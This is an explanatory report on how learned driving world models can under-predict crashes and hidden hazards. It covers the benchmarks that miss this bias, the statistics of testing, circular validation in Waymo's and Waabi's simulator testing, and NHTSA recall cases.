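| RaWMPC | The planner carries out plans it rates as risky | They follow the simulator's rules | Whether its predictions hold on real streets |
| World Engine | A traffic model changes paths in rebuilt scenes | They follow learned behaviour with hand-written corrections | Kinds of hazard that no log contains |

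Other people nearly always make room in ordinary logs but never do in AD-R1's synthetic clips, so its assumption produces the opposite of the usual error. This matters most for the car behind. If engineers used the same procedure to make the ego vehicle stop suddenly, the following car would keep its recorded speed and hit it every time. A model trained on many such clips would treat all hard braking as dangerous, even when braking would save a pedestrian.

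The shape of the synthetic paths could also mislead a model. Every path with AD-R1's characteristic drift ends in a collision or off the road, because the program aimed it there. The model might learn to predict a crash from the drift alone, just as it learned from logs to predict a clear street from a steady speed. Adding clips of the car drifting the same way through an empty space would break this link. RaWMPC gets some such examples automatically, whenever a plan it predicts will crash turns out to be harmless.

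World Engine may bring back the original problem through its traffic model, which receives the ego vehicle's planned action as an input. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted human driver always gave way under this arrangement. The program also pushes overlapping vehicles apart, smooths their paths and pulls them towards the nearest lane. These corrections make the traffic look realistic but remove some of the clumsy and illegal manoeuvres that cause crashes.

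Even so, an invented crash is easier to question than an assumption hidden in a learned model, because the developers have written down how they made the crash. A reader of the AD-R1 paper can object that other drivers would brake, and an engineer can then make them brake in half of the clips.

None of the methods reproduces how often hazards occur in real driving. Collisions make up 70 per cent of AD-R1's synthetic clips and therefore 14 per cent of its training samples. At one crash in 10,000 hours, only about one three-second clip in 12 million should contain the start of a crash. The excess of collisions does little harm when another car is visibly on a collision course, because the scene makes the outcome clear. It does far more harm when the danger is hidden. If the second car comes out in 1 of every 5 training clips with a van, a model that fits those clips will give it a probability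 of 20 per cent on a street where the true figure is 1 in 500. Engineers can correct the probability if they know both rates. They set the rate in the training clips themselves, but they have to estimate the real one from ordinary driving.

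## Tests that reveal missing hazards

Developers who add crashes to a world model's training data need to check whether the model now predicts crashes. The scores most papers report can't show this, because a model that never predicts a crash can still do well on ordinary driving logs.

### What the usual scores measure

The standard scores for video are the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). For FID, a trained image network converts each real and each generated frame into a list of numbers, called features. A program then compares the averages (μ) and covariances (Σ) of the real features (r) and the generated ones (g), using a formula that *HanoiWorld* (2026) reproduces:

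FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FVD applies the same idea to features of whole clips, so it also reflects motion. Lower scores are better. Both metrics compare one collection of videos with another and don't measure whether a particular scene ended as it should.

Suppose the second car pulls out from behind the van in 1 of 500 real clips and in none of the generated ones, which otherwise match the real clips. Its absence shifts the average of each feature by 1/500 of the amount the car changes that feature in a single clip. The formula squares that shift, so the mean term is 1/250,000 of the squared change. The covariance term also stays small, as long as ordinary clips vary in the same features.

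*A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists Vista's FID on nuScenes as 6.9 and its FVD as 89.4, compared with 15.8 and 122.7 for an earlier model, Drive-WM. Yet Vista generated only 9 per cent of the crashes in the dashcam test, against 86 per cent for the neutral world model. The two models' video scores on routine clips barely reflect that difference.

For trajectories, researchers usually report the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and real positions, or the final displacement error (FDE), which uses only the last position. A model that always predicts that the second car will stay parked is exactly right in 499 of 500 passes. If it is wrong by 4 metres in the remaining pass, its average error for that car is 8 millimetres. A model that predicts every manoeuvre correctly but misplaces the car by 10 centimetres each time would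 have an average error more than ten times as large.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, found a similar problem in three models that predict vehicle paths on US highways. Although their average errors differed, all three models correctly reproduced which vehicle reaches a merging point first, and all three had trouble with drivers who change lane to let someone in and with the gaps people leave between vehicles.

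Displacement error can also be used to test video models. A program estimates the ego vehicle's path from the generated video and compares it with the commanded path. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models this way, using simulated clips of manoeuvres such as emergency braking and lane changes. Ten models came within 20 per cent of real simulator footage's score for position. None reached 92 per cent of that footage's score for dynamics, which covers whether the tyres could produce the acceleration and whether the motion changes correctly with speed and road surface. Visual quality was only weakly related to either score. A model that stops the car too quickly on a wet road could show a near miss where there should be a crash, even if the car's path looks reasonable.

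### What the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 test

Most benchmarks for driving world models still mainly test realism and whether the ego vehicle goes where it should. The table relies partly on the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Scenes | What it scores | Does it check the outcome of unsafe actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-Bench | nuScenes | Whether the ego vehicle follows its commanded path | No |
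| DrivingGen | Real driving video | Realism, consistency, path following | No |
| WorldLens | nuScenes | Reconstruction, path following, usefulness, human preference | Not against a known outcome |
| What-If World | nuScenes | Whether changing one detail of a prompt has the right physical effect | Only the direction of the effect |
| VehDyn | Simulator | The ego vehicle's motion | Hard manoeuvres, but not collisions |
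| DriveOddsBench | Argoverse 2 logs | How often outcomes occur | No |
| Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | CARLA | Whether an event remains when the ego vehicle acts differently | Partly |
| Dashcam crash test | MM-AU | Whether the model generates the crash | Yes |
| Risk Foreseeing Benchmark | Edited nuScenes | Whether obstacles stay in place | Yes |

Some of these scores could favour a model that avoids generating crashes. DrivingGen rewards smooth changes of speed, but a car that hits something stops abruptly. *WorldLens* (2025) includes human-aligned measures of "behavioral safety". If these reward traffic that looks safe, a correct prediction of a crash would lose points. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists Vista and GEM among the models compared on DrivingGen, but a comparison of realism and path following can't show that crashes are missing from their predictions.

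*DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a planner needs, because it tests whether outcomes appear in rollouts as often as in reality. Each recorded scene has only one real ending, so its true probabilities are unknown. The benchmark therefore combines results from 200 scenes. For each scene, a model generates 16 rollouts, and a program measures a quantity such as the gap to the car ahead, then ranks the real value among the simulated ones. If the model's probabilities are right, all 17 possible ranks are equally likely, so the real value falls outside the range of the rollouts in 2/17, or 11.8 per cent, of cases.

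It fell outside in 28 to 61 per cent of cases for the eleven models tested, so all of them were too certain. The smaller Cosmos 3 model, Cosmos3-Nano, had the second-lowest rate at 29.5 per cent, while Vista, which received only one frame, reached 51.2 per cent. Two models made the less safe error of placing the car ahead too far away, while three, including Vista, placed it too close.

This is good evidence of overconfidence in ordinary traffic, but it has little bearing on rare hazards, because even a perfectly calibrated model would leave a 1-in-500 event out of all 16 rollouts about 97 per cent of the time. The ranks also don't reveal whether a model ignores the scene and draws its futures from the average of all scenes, so Liu and colleagues separately measure how much the scene improves each model's predictions.

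*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the benchmark most like the van example. Each of its 186 cases is run three times in CARLA. In the first run, an event occurs, such as a car coming out of a side street. In the second, the same event occurs while the ego vehicle accelerates, slows or stops. The third repeats the new ego motion without the event. The world model receives the opening shared by the runs and the new ego path, and must generate the next second of video. It scores 0 if the video resembles the third run and 1 if it matches the second. In the side-street cases, Vista scored 0.29 and another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.25.

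These low scores are weak evidence of optimistic bias. The car appears only after the model's input ends, so even a well-calibrated model would leave it out of most rollouts if such cars are rare. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that anyone asking what would have happened in a particular past drive should also use the rest of its recording. When they did, the scores rose to about 0.75, mostly because their program copied the car from the recording into the new view. The matched runs are still very useful. *BranchDrive* likewise takes several ego actions from one simulated scene, but warns against treating the results as exact real-world effects.

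### ReactBench-AD

Researchers can also test a planner directly by putting an obstacle in its path. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into 3,228 NAVSIM scenes and 1,045 scenes from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI dataset. It places each object where the ego vehicle's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recording. The object appears consistently in all the edited cameras and earlier frames, and the edits change only the pixels of the object and its shadow. A standard detector found the object in 99.3 per cent of the edited front-camera images, so the objects are clearly recognisable.

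The researchers tested four vision-language-action models, which build on a language model that also reads images, and two world-action models, which build on a video generator. Each model plans once for the original scene and once for the edited one. Both plans are then scored in the edited scene:

ΔP = P(plan made with the object) − P(plan made without it)

On NAVSIM, P is the share of plans that avoid at-fault collisions and stay on the road. PhysicalAI has no map data, so P there is only the share of plans that avoid collisions. Subtracting the second score accounts for plans that would have stopped short of the object anyway.

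The table gives the results for a stationary car two seconds ahead. The last column covers only scenes where both plans end in an at-fault collision.

| Model | Scenes | Safe plans made without the car | Safe plans made with it | Change in contact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 3.7% | 32.5% | −7.3 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 10.2% | 32.6% | −4.2 km/h |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.5% | 3.8% | −0.7 km/h |
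| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.1% | 2.0% | −1.1 km/h |
| DriveWAM (world-action) | NAVSIM | 0.2% | 5.8% | −0.8 km/h |
| SimWAM (world-action) | NAVSIM | 0.1% | 2.4% | −0.8 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI | 1.7% | 27.4% | −8.5 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2 | PhysicalAI | 2.0% | 27.2% | −7.0 km/h |

These are poor results, because stopping in time doesn't require emergency braking. With two seconds' warning, a car moving at a steady speed v can stop within the available distance, 2v, by decelerating at v²/(2 × 2v), or v/4. At 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, that is 2.8 m/s². With only half a second's warning, no model's share of safe plans rose by as much as one percentage point, although braking at 8 m/s² would have prevented the collision in most scenes.

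The inserted objects are not fully photorealistic, so the researchers also tested the models on 308 real images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed and past motion reported to the model. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM produced no safe plan when the vehicle was a second away or less, so editing artefacts can't be the main reason these three models failed. But the benchmark scores a single plan, whereas a moving car replans repeatedly and might brake harder a moment later.

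### Failing to predict and failing to brake

ReactBench-AD tests policies, so a weak reaction doesn't by itself show that a world model is faulty. A policy might hit the other car because it failed to detect the car, predicted that the car would move away, or predicted a collision but didn't brake. Only the second is an error in predicting what the other car will do.

The two Alpamayo models help to separate these causes because they write out their reasoning before planning, and their failures are mostly failures to act. When a pedestrian was inserted, the reasoning nearly always switched to slowing or stopping and mentioned the pedestrian, yet most plans still ended in a collision. The models recognised a standing pedestrian in the lane at similar rates, 60 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5 and 56 per cent for Alpamayo 2. But with two seconds' warning on PhysicalAI, the gain in safe plans was 35.7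 points for Alpamayo 1.5 and 15.9 points for Alpamayo 2, because Alpamayo 1.5 braked harder.

By contrast, Alpamayo 1.5 described the stationary car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24 per cent. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, as if the car were moving. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to expect vehicles ahead to be moving. This error looks much more like a laundered assumption, and it resembles the crash rollout in which Vista made the lead car match the ego vehicle's speed.

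However, a model's written reasoning may not determine its plan. The researchers tested this by combining the images from one version of a scene with the reasoning from the other. Showing the object in the images appeared to help more than mentioning it in the reasoning, although the right reasoning also helped once the object was visible. When they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with an instruction to stop immediately, its share of collision-free plans rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no replacement text changed the share by more than 2.6 points. Correcting a false statement about the car in the reasoning would therefore not be enough to make either model safe.

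ReactBench-AD scores only the plan. DriveWAM would allow a more direct check of the prediction, because the same network generates both its plan and its future video. If the video shows the ego vehicle hitting the inserted car, the prediction is right and the plan is wrong. If the video shows the inserted car driving away or disappearing, the prediction is wrong too.

The researchers then taught ReCogDrive to brake. They built target trajectories that follow the recorded path but slow steadily to a stop one metre before the object, braking at no more than 8 m/s². A third of the training examples had an object in the path, a third had one safely to the side, and a third were unedited. The harmless objects were included so that the model wouldn't learn to brake whenever an image looked edited. Training changed only the part of the model that produces the trajectory, and took 276 steps.

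| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans, inserted objects | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| Gain in safe plans, animals absent from training | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| PDMS on ordinary scenes | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The improvement is large and barely reduces performance in ordinary driving. The part that interprets images did not change, so it presumably already contained the information that the path was blocked. The PDMS would have shown almost none of the improvement, and it can even change in the wrong direction. The original reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive's PDMS by 4.3 points but reduced its gain in safe plans for stationary cars from 4.9 to 3.3 points at speeds below 20 km/h.

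Two other studies from 2026 edited real scenes in a similar way. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed a pedestrian instead of adding one. They counted a response as avoidance only if the pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least as much. They tested six policies on 246 NAVSIM scenes at three speeds. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. In only 15 of those cases (1.9 per cent) did the plan made with the pedestrian count as avoidance. They also darkened the images to imitate night, which usually changed the plan more than removing the pedestrian did. The darkening is a useful control because a plan can change for reasons unrelated to the hazard. One weakness is that two of the three speeds were invented, which may confuse models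 that also receive earlier frames.

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to add hazards to nuScenes, from people stepping out to collapsed road surfaces. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes, divided into 21 tasks. Seven planners entered the marked danger area in 78 to 92 per cent of the edited scenes. The benchmark covers a much wider range of hazards than ReactBench-AD, but its rates don't subtract how often the planners would have entered the same area without the hazard. It also relies on the editor leaving the rest of the image unchanged, whereas ReactBench-AD checks this automatically for every image.

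### A test for the visible car

ReactBench-AD's edited scenes could test a world model as well as a policy. Engineers would give the model the edited images and command it to follow the path the car originally drove, which runs straight through the inserted object. This would also avoid a weakness of the dashcam test, where the recorded path might show how the crash stopped the car. The original drive in ReactBench-AD continued normally, so its path doesn't give away a collision.

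For the van scene, the inserted object would be the second car, with its front half already in the lane. Each scene would need several versions:

- the second car in the lane, with an ego path that runs through it
- the same images, with an ego path that stops before it
- the same street without the second car
- a near miss, in which the second car stops just outside the ego vehicle's path

The first version measures collision recall. Engineers would start it at the same four times before impact as the dashcam test. Only the last start, half a second before impact, makes the collision practically certain, because a car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² moves just 25 centimetres in that time. The last two versions measure false collisions, and they include near misses because the dashcam test's safe clips contained few or none.

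In the second version of the running example, the danger comes from behind, so the model needs a rear camera view. Suppose the ego vehicle is stopped behind the van, with no room on either side, and a car 6 metres behind it is approaching at 10 m/s. Even if the car's driver is already braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 8.3 metres to stop, so a rollout in which it stops in time is wrong. In the matched safe scene, the same car would be 30 metres away with its brake lights on.

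### A test for the hidden car

If a van completely hides a second car, no model can distinguish the scene from one without the car. Engineers therefore have to run many rollouts and compare how often a car emerges from behind the van with how often one should.

Engineers can't simply choose a rate in a simulator, because a model trained on real streets would not have learned that rate. They could instead train a copy of the model on logs of simulated traffic that matches the busier street described earlier, then give it the command to pass at full speed. The correct rate is 2 per cent, but a biased model would predict about 0.11 per cent.

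Engineers can distinguish these two answers with 400 rollouts. On average, a correct model would produce the car about eight times and the biased one less than once. If engineers call the model biased when the car appears fewer than three times, they will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time, whether the model is correct or biased. At 23 seconds a rollout, the speed of the neutral world model, the test takes about two and a half hours on one graphics card. Measuring a rate of 2 per cent to within a quarter of its value takes about 3,000 rollouts, or 19 hours.

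Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can start from the same images and compare how often another car pulls out when the ego vehicle keeps going and when it slows down. The other driver needs about a second to notice and respond to a change in the ego vehicle's speed, so during that first second the car should start to pull out equally often in both cases. If it does so much less often when the ego vehicle keeps going, the model is treating the commanded speed as evidence that the street is clear. This comparison doesn't require knowing how often cars pull out in reality. To check that rate as well, engineers could mount a camera above a real street and count how often cars pull out across all approaches.

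The same method works for the car behind, whose driver's attention is hidden much as the second car is hidden by the van. Suppose the car behind is 30 metres away and hasn't begun to brake. In the first second, it should brake equally often whether the ego vehicle stays put or rolls forward, but a biased model would show it braking more often when the ego vehicle stays put.

### How many scenes the test needs

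The bound used earlier for events missing from a log also applies to missed collisions. If a model generates the collision in all n scenes where it is certain, a miss rate below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, requires

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 scenes with no misses. If engineers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need 473 scenes, and for two misses they need 628. Each rollout must use a different scene, because 299 rollouts of the same street show only how the model handles that street. Testing both the car in front and the car behind takes 299 scenes for each.

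The 100 scenes in the dashcam test are too few for this, because even a perfect result would only show that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent. A larger test is practical. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* drew those scenes from MM-AU validation data that yielded 733 crash clips, and ReactBench-AD has more than 3,000 NAVSIM scenes. Running 299 rollouts would take about two hours.

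A model needs a miss rate well below 1 per cent to pass reliably. If it misses 0.5 per cent of collisions, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 scenes without a miss. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. Engineers would need a larger sample to show that false collisions occur less than once an hour, about 2,700 safe four-second clips without a false collision.

### What would count against the charge of bias

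| Part of the test | Failure it would detect | Result that would count against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Second car visibly in the path | The model moves or removes the car, or stops the ego vehicle | No miss in 299 scenes |
| Empty street and near misses | The model expects a crash too readily | Few false collisions, so high recall isn't just pessimism |
| Hidden car, fast and slow passes | The model treats speed as evidence of a clear street | The car comes out equally often |
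| Hidden car, simulated logs | The model learns the drivers' success rate instead of the road's risk | The car comes out in about 2% of full-speed rollouts |
| Car behind, too close to stop | The model assumes that following drivers always stop | No miss in 299 scenes |
| Car behind, ego vehicle stays or moves | The model treats staying put as evidence that the driver behind will brake | The driver brakes equally often |

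A model could also fail the visible test because it is bad at keeping small or fast-moving objects in the picture, rather than because it is biased towards safety. The version in which the ego vehicle stops early separates these explanations, because it uses the same images as the collision version and changes only the commanded path. If the second car disappears equally often in both versions, the model has a general problem keeping objects in the picture. If the car disappears only when the commanded path runs through it, the model is changing the scene in a way that favours safe outcomes.

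## Whether a learned simulator can serve as evidence of safety

Before releasing new driving software, a company can run it through millions of simulated passes of the stopped van and count the collisions. If the simulator is a learned world model, a low count may mean that the software is careful, or that the simulator hardly ever generates the second car. The count is least informative when the software also learned to drive in that model, or in another one trained on the same logs, a problem called circular validation. Neither the training nor the test then requires the software to slow down for a hidden car.

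### How a test can share the policy's mistake

On the busier street described earlier, a car pulls out in 2 per cent of approaches, but a model trained on careful drivers' logs may generate this in only about 0.11 per cent of full-speed passes. Suppose every such car causes a collision, and the company accepts at most 20 collisions in 10,000 passes. A policy that always keeps its speed would pass the test with about 11 collisions in the simulator, but would have about 200 on the real street.

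Testing the simulator on held-out logs doesn't reveal the error. Such a test can show that a model has memorised its training data, but if similar drivers recorded both sets of logs, then in both sets the street is usually clear when a car keeps its speed.

A second simulator helps if its gaps differ from the first's. Suppose the simulator used to train a driving system and the one used to test it each lack one kind of hazard in ten. If their gaps are unrelated, only one kind in 100 is missing from both, but if they learned from the same logs, as many as one in ten could be. A test simulator trained partly on crash videos from outside the fleet is therefore a better check than a larger one trained on the same fleet's recordings.

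Waymo says that without its AI Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles as well as the miles driven on roads. In simulation, it can evaluate driving only in situations the simulator generates. If the simulator leaves out a hazard, driving fast down the empty street looks like good driving. The Critic's review of real miles is more likely to reveal a hazard missing from the simulator.

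Waymo's cars also carry a separate AI system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that risk a collision. A speed limit near blind spots would work even if no driving log contained a hidden car, but a collision check depends on correctly predicting where other road users will be.

Zou raises a different concern, that a company's simulator, planner, monitoring software and safety case may rest on different assumptions. Using the same assumptions throughout would make the system easier to analyse, but it could also spread a wrong assumption to every part. The company would still have to check the shared assumptions against real events.

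### The critics and Waymo's reply

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, objects to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, she calls this "the ultimate in hubris" and predicts that it will cause deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, asks where the ground truth is when "you have AI talking to AI."

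Neither Koopman nor Cummings wants companies to stop using simulation. Koopman considers it essential for teaching cars to drive, but says that even the best simulator can't account for every random hazard. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings recommends doing some testing in simulation but most of it in the real world, because coding errors can stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes them. The circularity argument supports both critics when all the evidence comes from models trained on similar data, but it is weaker when a company also compares its simulator with what happened on the road.

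Waymo replied to the critics with its safety record. In 127 million miles without a human driver, it reports about a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries or deaths as human drivers would have had, and about a thirteenth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence about the cars, and it isn't circular, because it comes from real crashes rather than simulated ones. It is also indirect evidence for Waymo's testing, which relies heavily on simulation. If many common hazards had been missing from the simulator, worse software would probably have reached the road.

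The record is less informative about very rare events. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, puts the rate for human drivers at about one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have a 28 per cent chance of covering 127 million miles without a death. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does better. Waymo's later total of 271 million miles is close to that, but it combines many versions of the software. A new version has no driverless miles of its own when the company decides whether to release it, so that decision has to rely on other evidence.

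### Waabi's paired test

Raquel Urtasun's company, Waabi, develops self-driving trucks and tests its simulator by repeating real drives in it. Engineers rebuild a recorded scene, including the weather, the road surface and the other road users. They start the simulator from a moment in the recording and run the same version of the driving software in a closed loop. They then measure how far the simulated truck's path departs from the real one:

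realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7 per cent for its simulator, which means an error of about 10 centimetres for every 30 metres travelled, according to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. The company uses many thousands of snippets of about 20 seconds each, because no simulator can reproduce complex interactions for much longer.

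This answers Koopman's question about ground truth well, at least for the situations Waabi recorded. The test covers the simulated sensors, the delays in the onboard computer and the truck's dynamics together, so it is much more demanding than a comparison of how realistic the images look. Waymo says its own world model is the most realistic yet, based on internal benchmarks, but Axios reports no comparable figure from Waymo or other companies.

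The snippets are unlikely to contain the rarest events. At 30 m/s, 10,000 of them cover about 3,700 miles. Urtasun estimates that human drivers have one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles, so the chance that the snippets include one is about 0.04 per cent. The five published examples show a truck changing lanes, taking an exit and making room for merging traffic, with scores between 99.0 and 99.8 per cent.

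An average can also hide a serious failure. If the real truck brakes hard for a hazard that the simulator leaves out, the relative error for that snippet might be 50 per cent. One such snippet in 1,000 would lower the overall score only from 99.70 to 99.65 per cent. Small errors can also matter if they accumulate. An error of 10 centimetres per 30 metres that keeps growing at the same rate reaches 2 metres after 20 seconds, enough to turn a collision into a near miss.

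The test also compares only drives in which the software chose the action. Suppose the software passes a stopped vehicle only when its sensors show some sign that the way is clear. A simulator that treats the truck's speed as that sign will match all of those passes, but it will be wrong about a truck made to keep going whatever its sensors show. Engineers could test for this on a track by choosing the truck's speed at random. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a useful tool that adds simulated hazards to the sensor data of a real truck as it drives. Engineers can make a hazard appear whatever the truck is doing, and the truck's braking is real, but how the simulated road users behave still depends on the simulator.

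Urtasun calls the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving, which is too strong a claim for a company's own test described in a blog post. In the Transport Topics article, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, calls the result strong but says its significance is unclear without technical details. Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that the match had to hold across many situations "that reflect reality". For rare events, nobody outside Waabi can tell whether the tested situations meet that condition.

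### Matching crash statistics

Engineers can also check whether crashes and near misses happen as often in the simulator as on the road. Urtasun objects that the totals can match even when the causes differ. The software might brake hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians, and on the road because it falsely detects pieces of discarded tyre. This is a good reason to keep doing paired tests. But engineers can't estimate a probability from a single drive, so they need totals to find out whether a simulator produces too few crashes.

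NeuralNDE, a traffic simulator researchers at the University of Michigan published in 2023, was an early attempt to get these totals right. A neural network learned from recordings how vehicles move in response to one another. A second network corrected movements that would lead to a crash. A third component, the conflict critic, let some of those crashes happen, with a probability the researchers adjusted to match real crash data. They simulated a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor and compared the simulator's crash rate, crash types and near misses with real ones.

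The agreement on crash rate is weak evidence that NeuralNDE can predict crashes, because the researchers fitted the simulator to that rate. Agreement on quantities they didn't fit is stronger evidence. NeuralNDE also simulated vehicle paths in a small area that roadside sensors could observe, whereas a camera-based world model has to work on streets where much of the traffic is out of view.

Later work has extended parts of this approach. TeraSim (2025), also from Michigan, uses simulated traffic to look for unknown failures and estimate a self-driving system's crash rate. DriveOddsBench tests learned world models on how often ordinary outcomes occur, but doesn't measure crash rates. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) describes a 2026 study by researchers at Michigan and Feng Shuo of Tsinghua University, who also worked on NeuralNDE. They found a "seesaw effect", in which safety training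 improved a policy in some situations and made it worse in others. A company therefore has to repeat the whole range of tests after each fix, and needs realistic frequencies for these situations to judge whether the gains outweigh the losses.

Estimating a real crash rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 61 crashes, by the formula used earlier for rollouts. An independent study found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, so 61 crashes would take about 48 million miles, a total the company passed long ago. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, the same estimate would take about 6 billion miles. Waymo can therefore check its simulator's total crash rate against real driving, but it can't yet check the rate of deaths in the same way.

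Near misses are more common than crashes, so engineers can measure their rate with much less driving. But a model that stops the ego vehicle just before every collision, as GEM did behind the crossing van, could produce a realistic number of near misses and no crashes. The total number of crashes can also mislead, because extra rear-end collisions may offset a lack of collisions with hidden vehicles. Comparing crashes by type would reveal this quickly. If hidden vehicles cause a tenth of real crashes, a correct simulator would produce 100 crashes with none caused by a hidden vehicle only about 0.003 per cent of the time.

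### Wrong expectations on real roads

Recall filings, which companies write and submit to NHTSA, describe cases in which a self-driving system's expectation about traffic or the road proved wrong. In the four filings discussed below, the company left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported". The filings don't state whether the expectation was learned or programmed, and they don't mention a world model, so they aren't evidence that a world model caused these failures. They do show what a simulator would need to contain to reveal such failures in advance.

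On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car had detected both sections of the bus as the bus left a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

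The software predicted that a hidden object would keep moving as it had before. Remembering the front section was reasonable, but the software should have given more weight to the visible rear section, which was slowing down. A January software release introduced the fault, and Cruise corrected it in all 300 affected units within two days of the crash. The speed of the fix might suggest that Cruise changed a programmed rule rather than retrained a network, but this is only a guess.

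In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings instead writes that Cruise's model estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. Cruise's filing mentions neither point, but it is probably the better source for what the software did, since Cruise had the software's records and wrote the report for a regulator after investigating. In both accounts, the software relied on a model over what the sensors were detecting.

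Waymo issued a recall in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, several minutes apart, in Phoenix in December 2023. Nobody was hurt. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says its software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. The software presumably predicted that the pickup would line up behind the tow truck or move in the direction its wheels were pointing, but Waymo doesn't specify. Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, but all 444 recalled vehicles had the same flaw, so a second car offered no protection against the first car's mistake. For the same reason, a second simulator offers no protection against a gap it shares with the first.

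The flooding recall of May 2026 concerned a driving decision more than a prediction about traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept driving. The software in effect treated a lower speed as safe enough. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, which may have influenced the design. Three months before the recall, Waymo had published a generated video of a flooded cul-de-sac, so its world model could already render floods. It is unknown whether Waymo used such scenes to test this decision. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its 3,791 vehicles could drive.

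The construction-zone recall began when six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. DoNews notes that missing a sign is a perception problem and ranking the risks wrongly is a planning problem, so the recall can't simply be blamed on a world model. In June, Waymo updated the software on all its driverless vehicles and began returning to freeways.

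The problem recurred, with eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state regulator cited recurring incursions despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

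Two other cases from November 2026 bear on Waymo's testing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a separate recall after a car followed a police officer's directions, had its view of the officer briefly blocked, and then had a collision. Again, the car had detected a person and then lost sight of them. In the other case, NHTSA is investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses, since most of the violations happened after the update.

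### Using failures as tests

Engineers could use each of these incidents to test a simulator that wasn't trained on it. They would keep a copy of the simulator from before the incident, start the simulation a few seconds before the mistake, run the software that was in the car at the time, and record how often the mistake occurs. They would also need similar scenes in which the software behaved correctly, to check that the simulator doesn't produce the mistake too often.

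Waymo could run the updated freeway software in a copy of its simulator from June 2026 and compare the results with the later incidents. This would show whether simulation could have revealed that the fix was incomplete. Waymo's filing describes the changes to the software but not how the company tested them. If Waymo did run simulated tests before returning to freeways, they either missed the remaining failures or made them look rare enough to accept.

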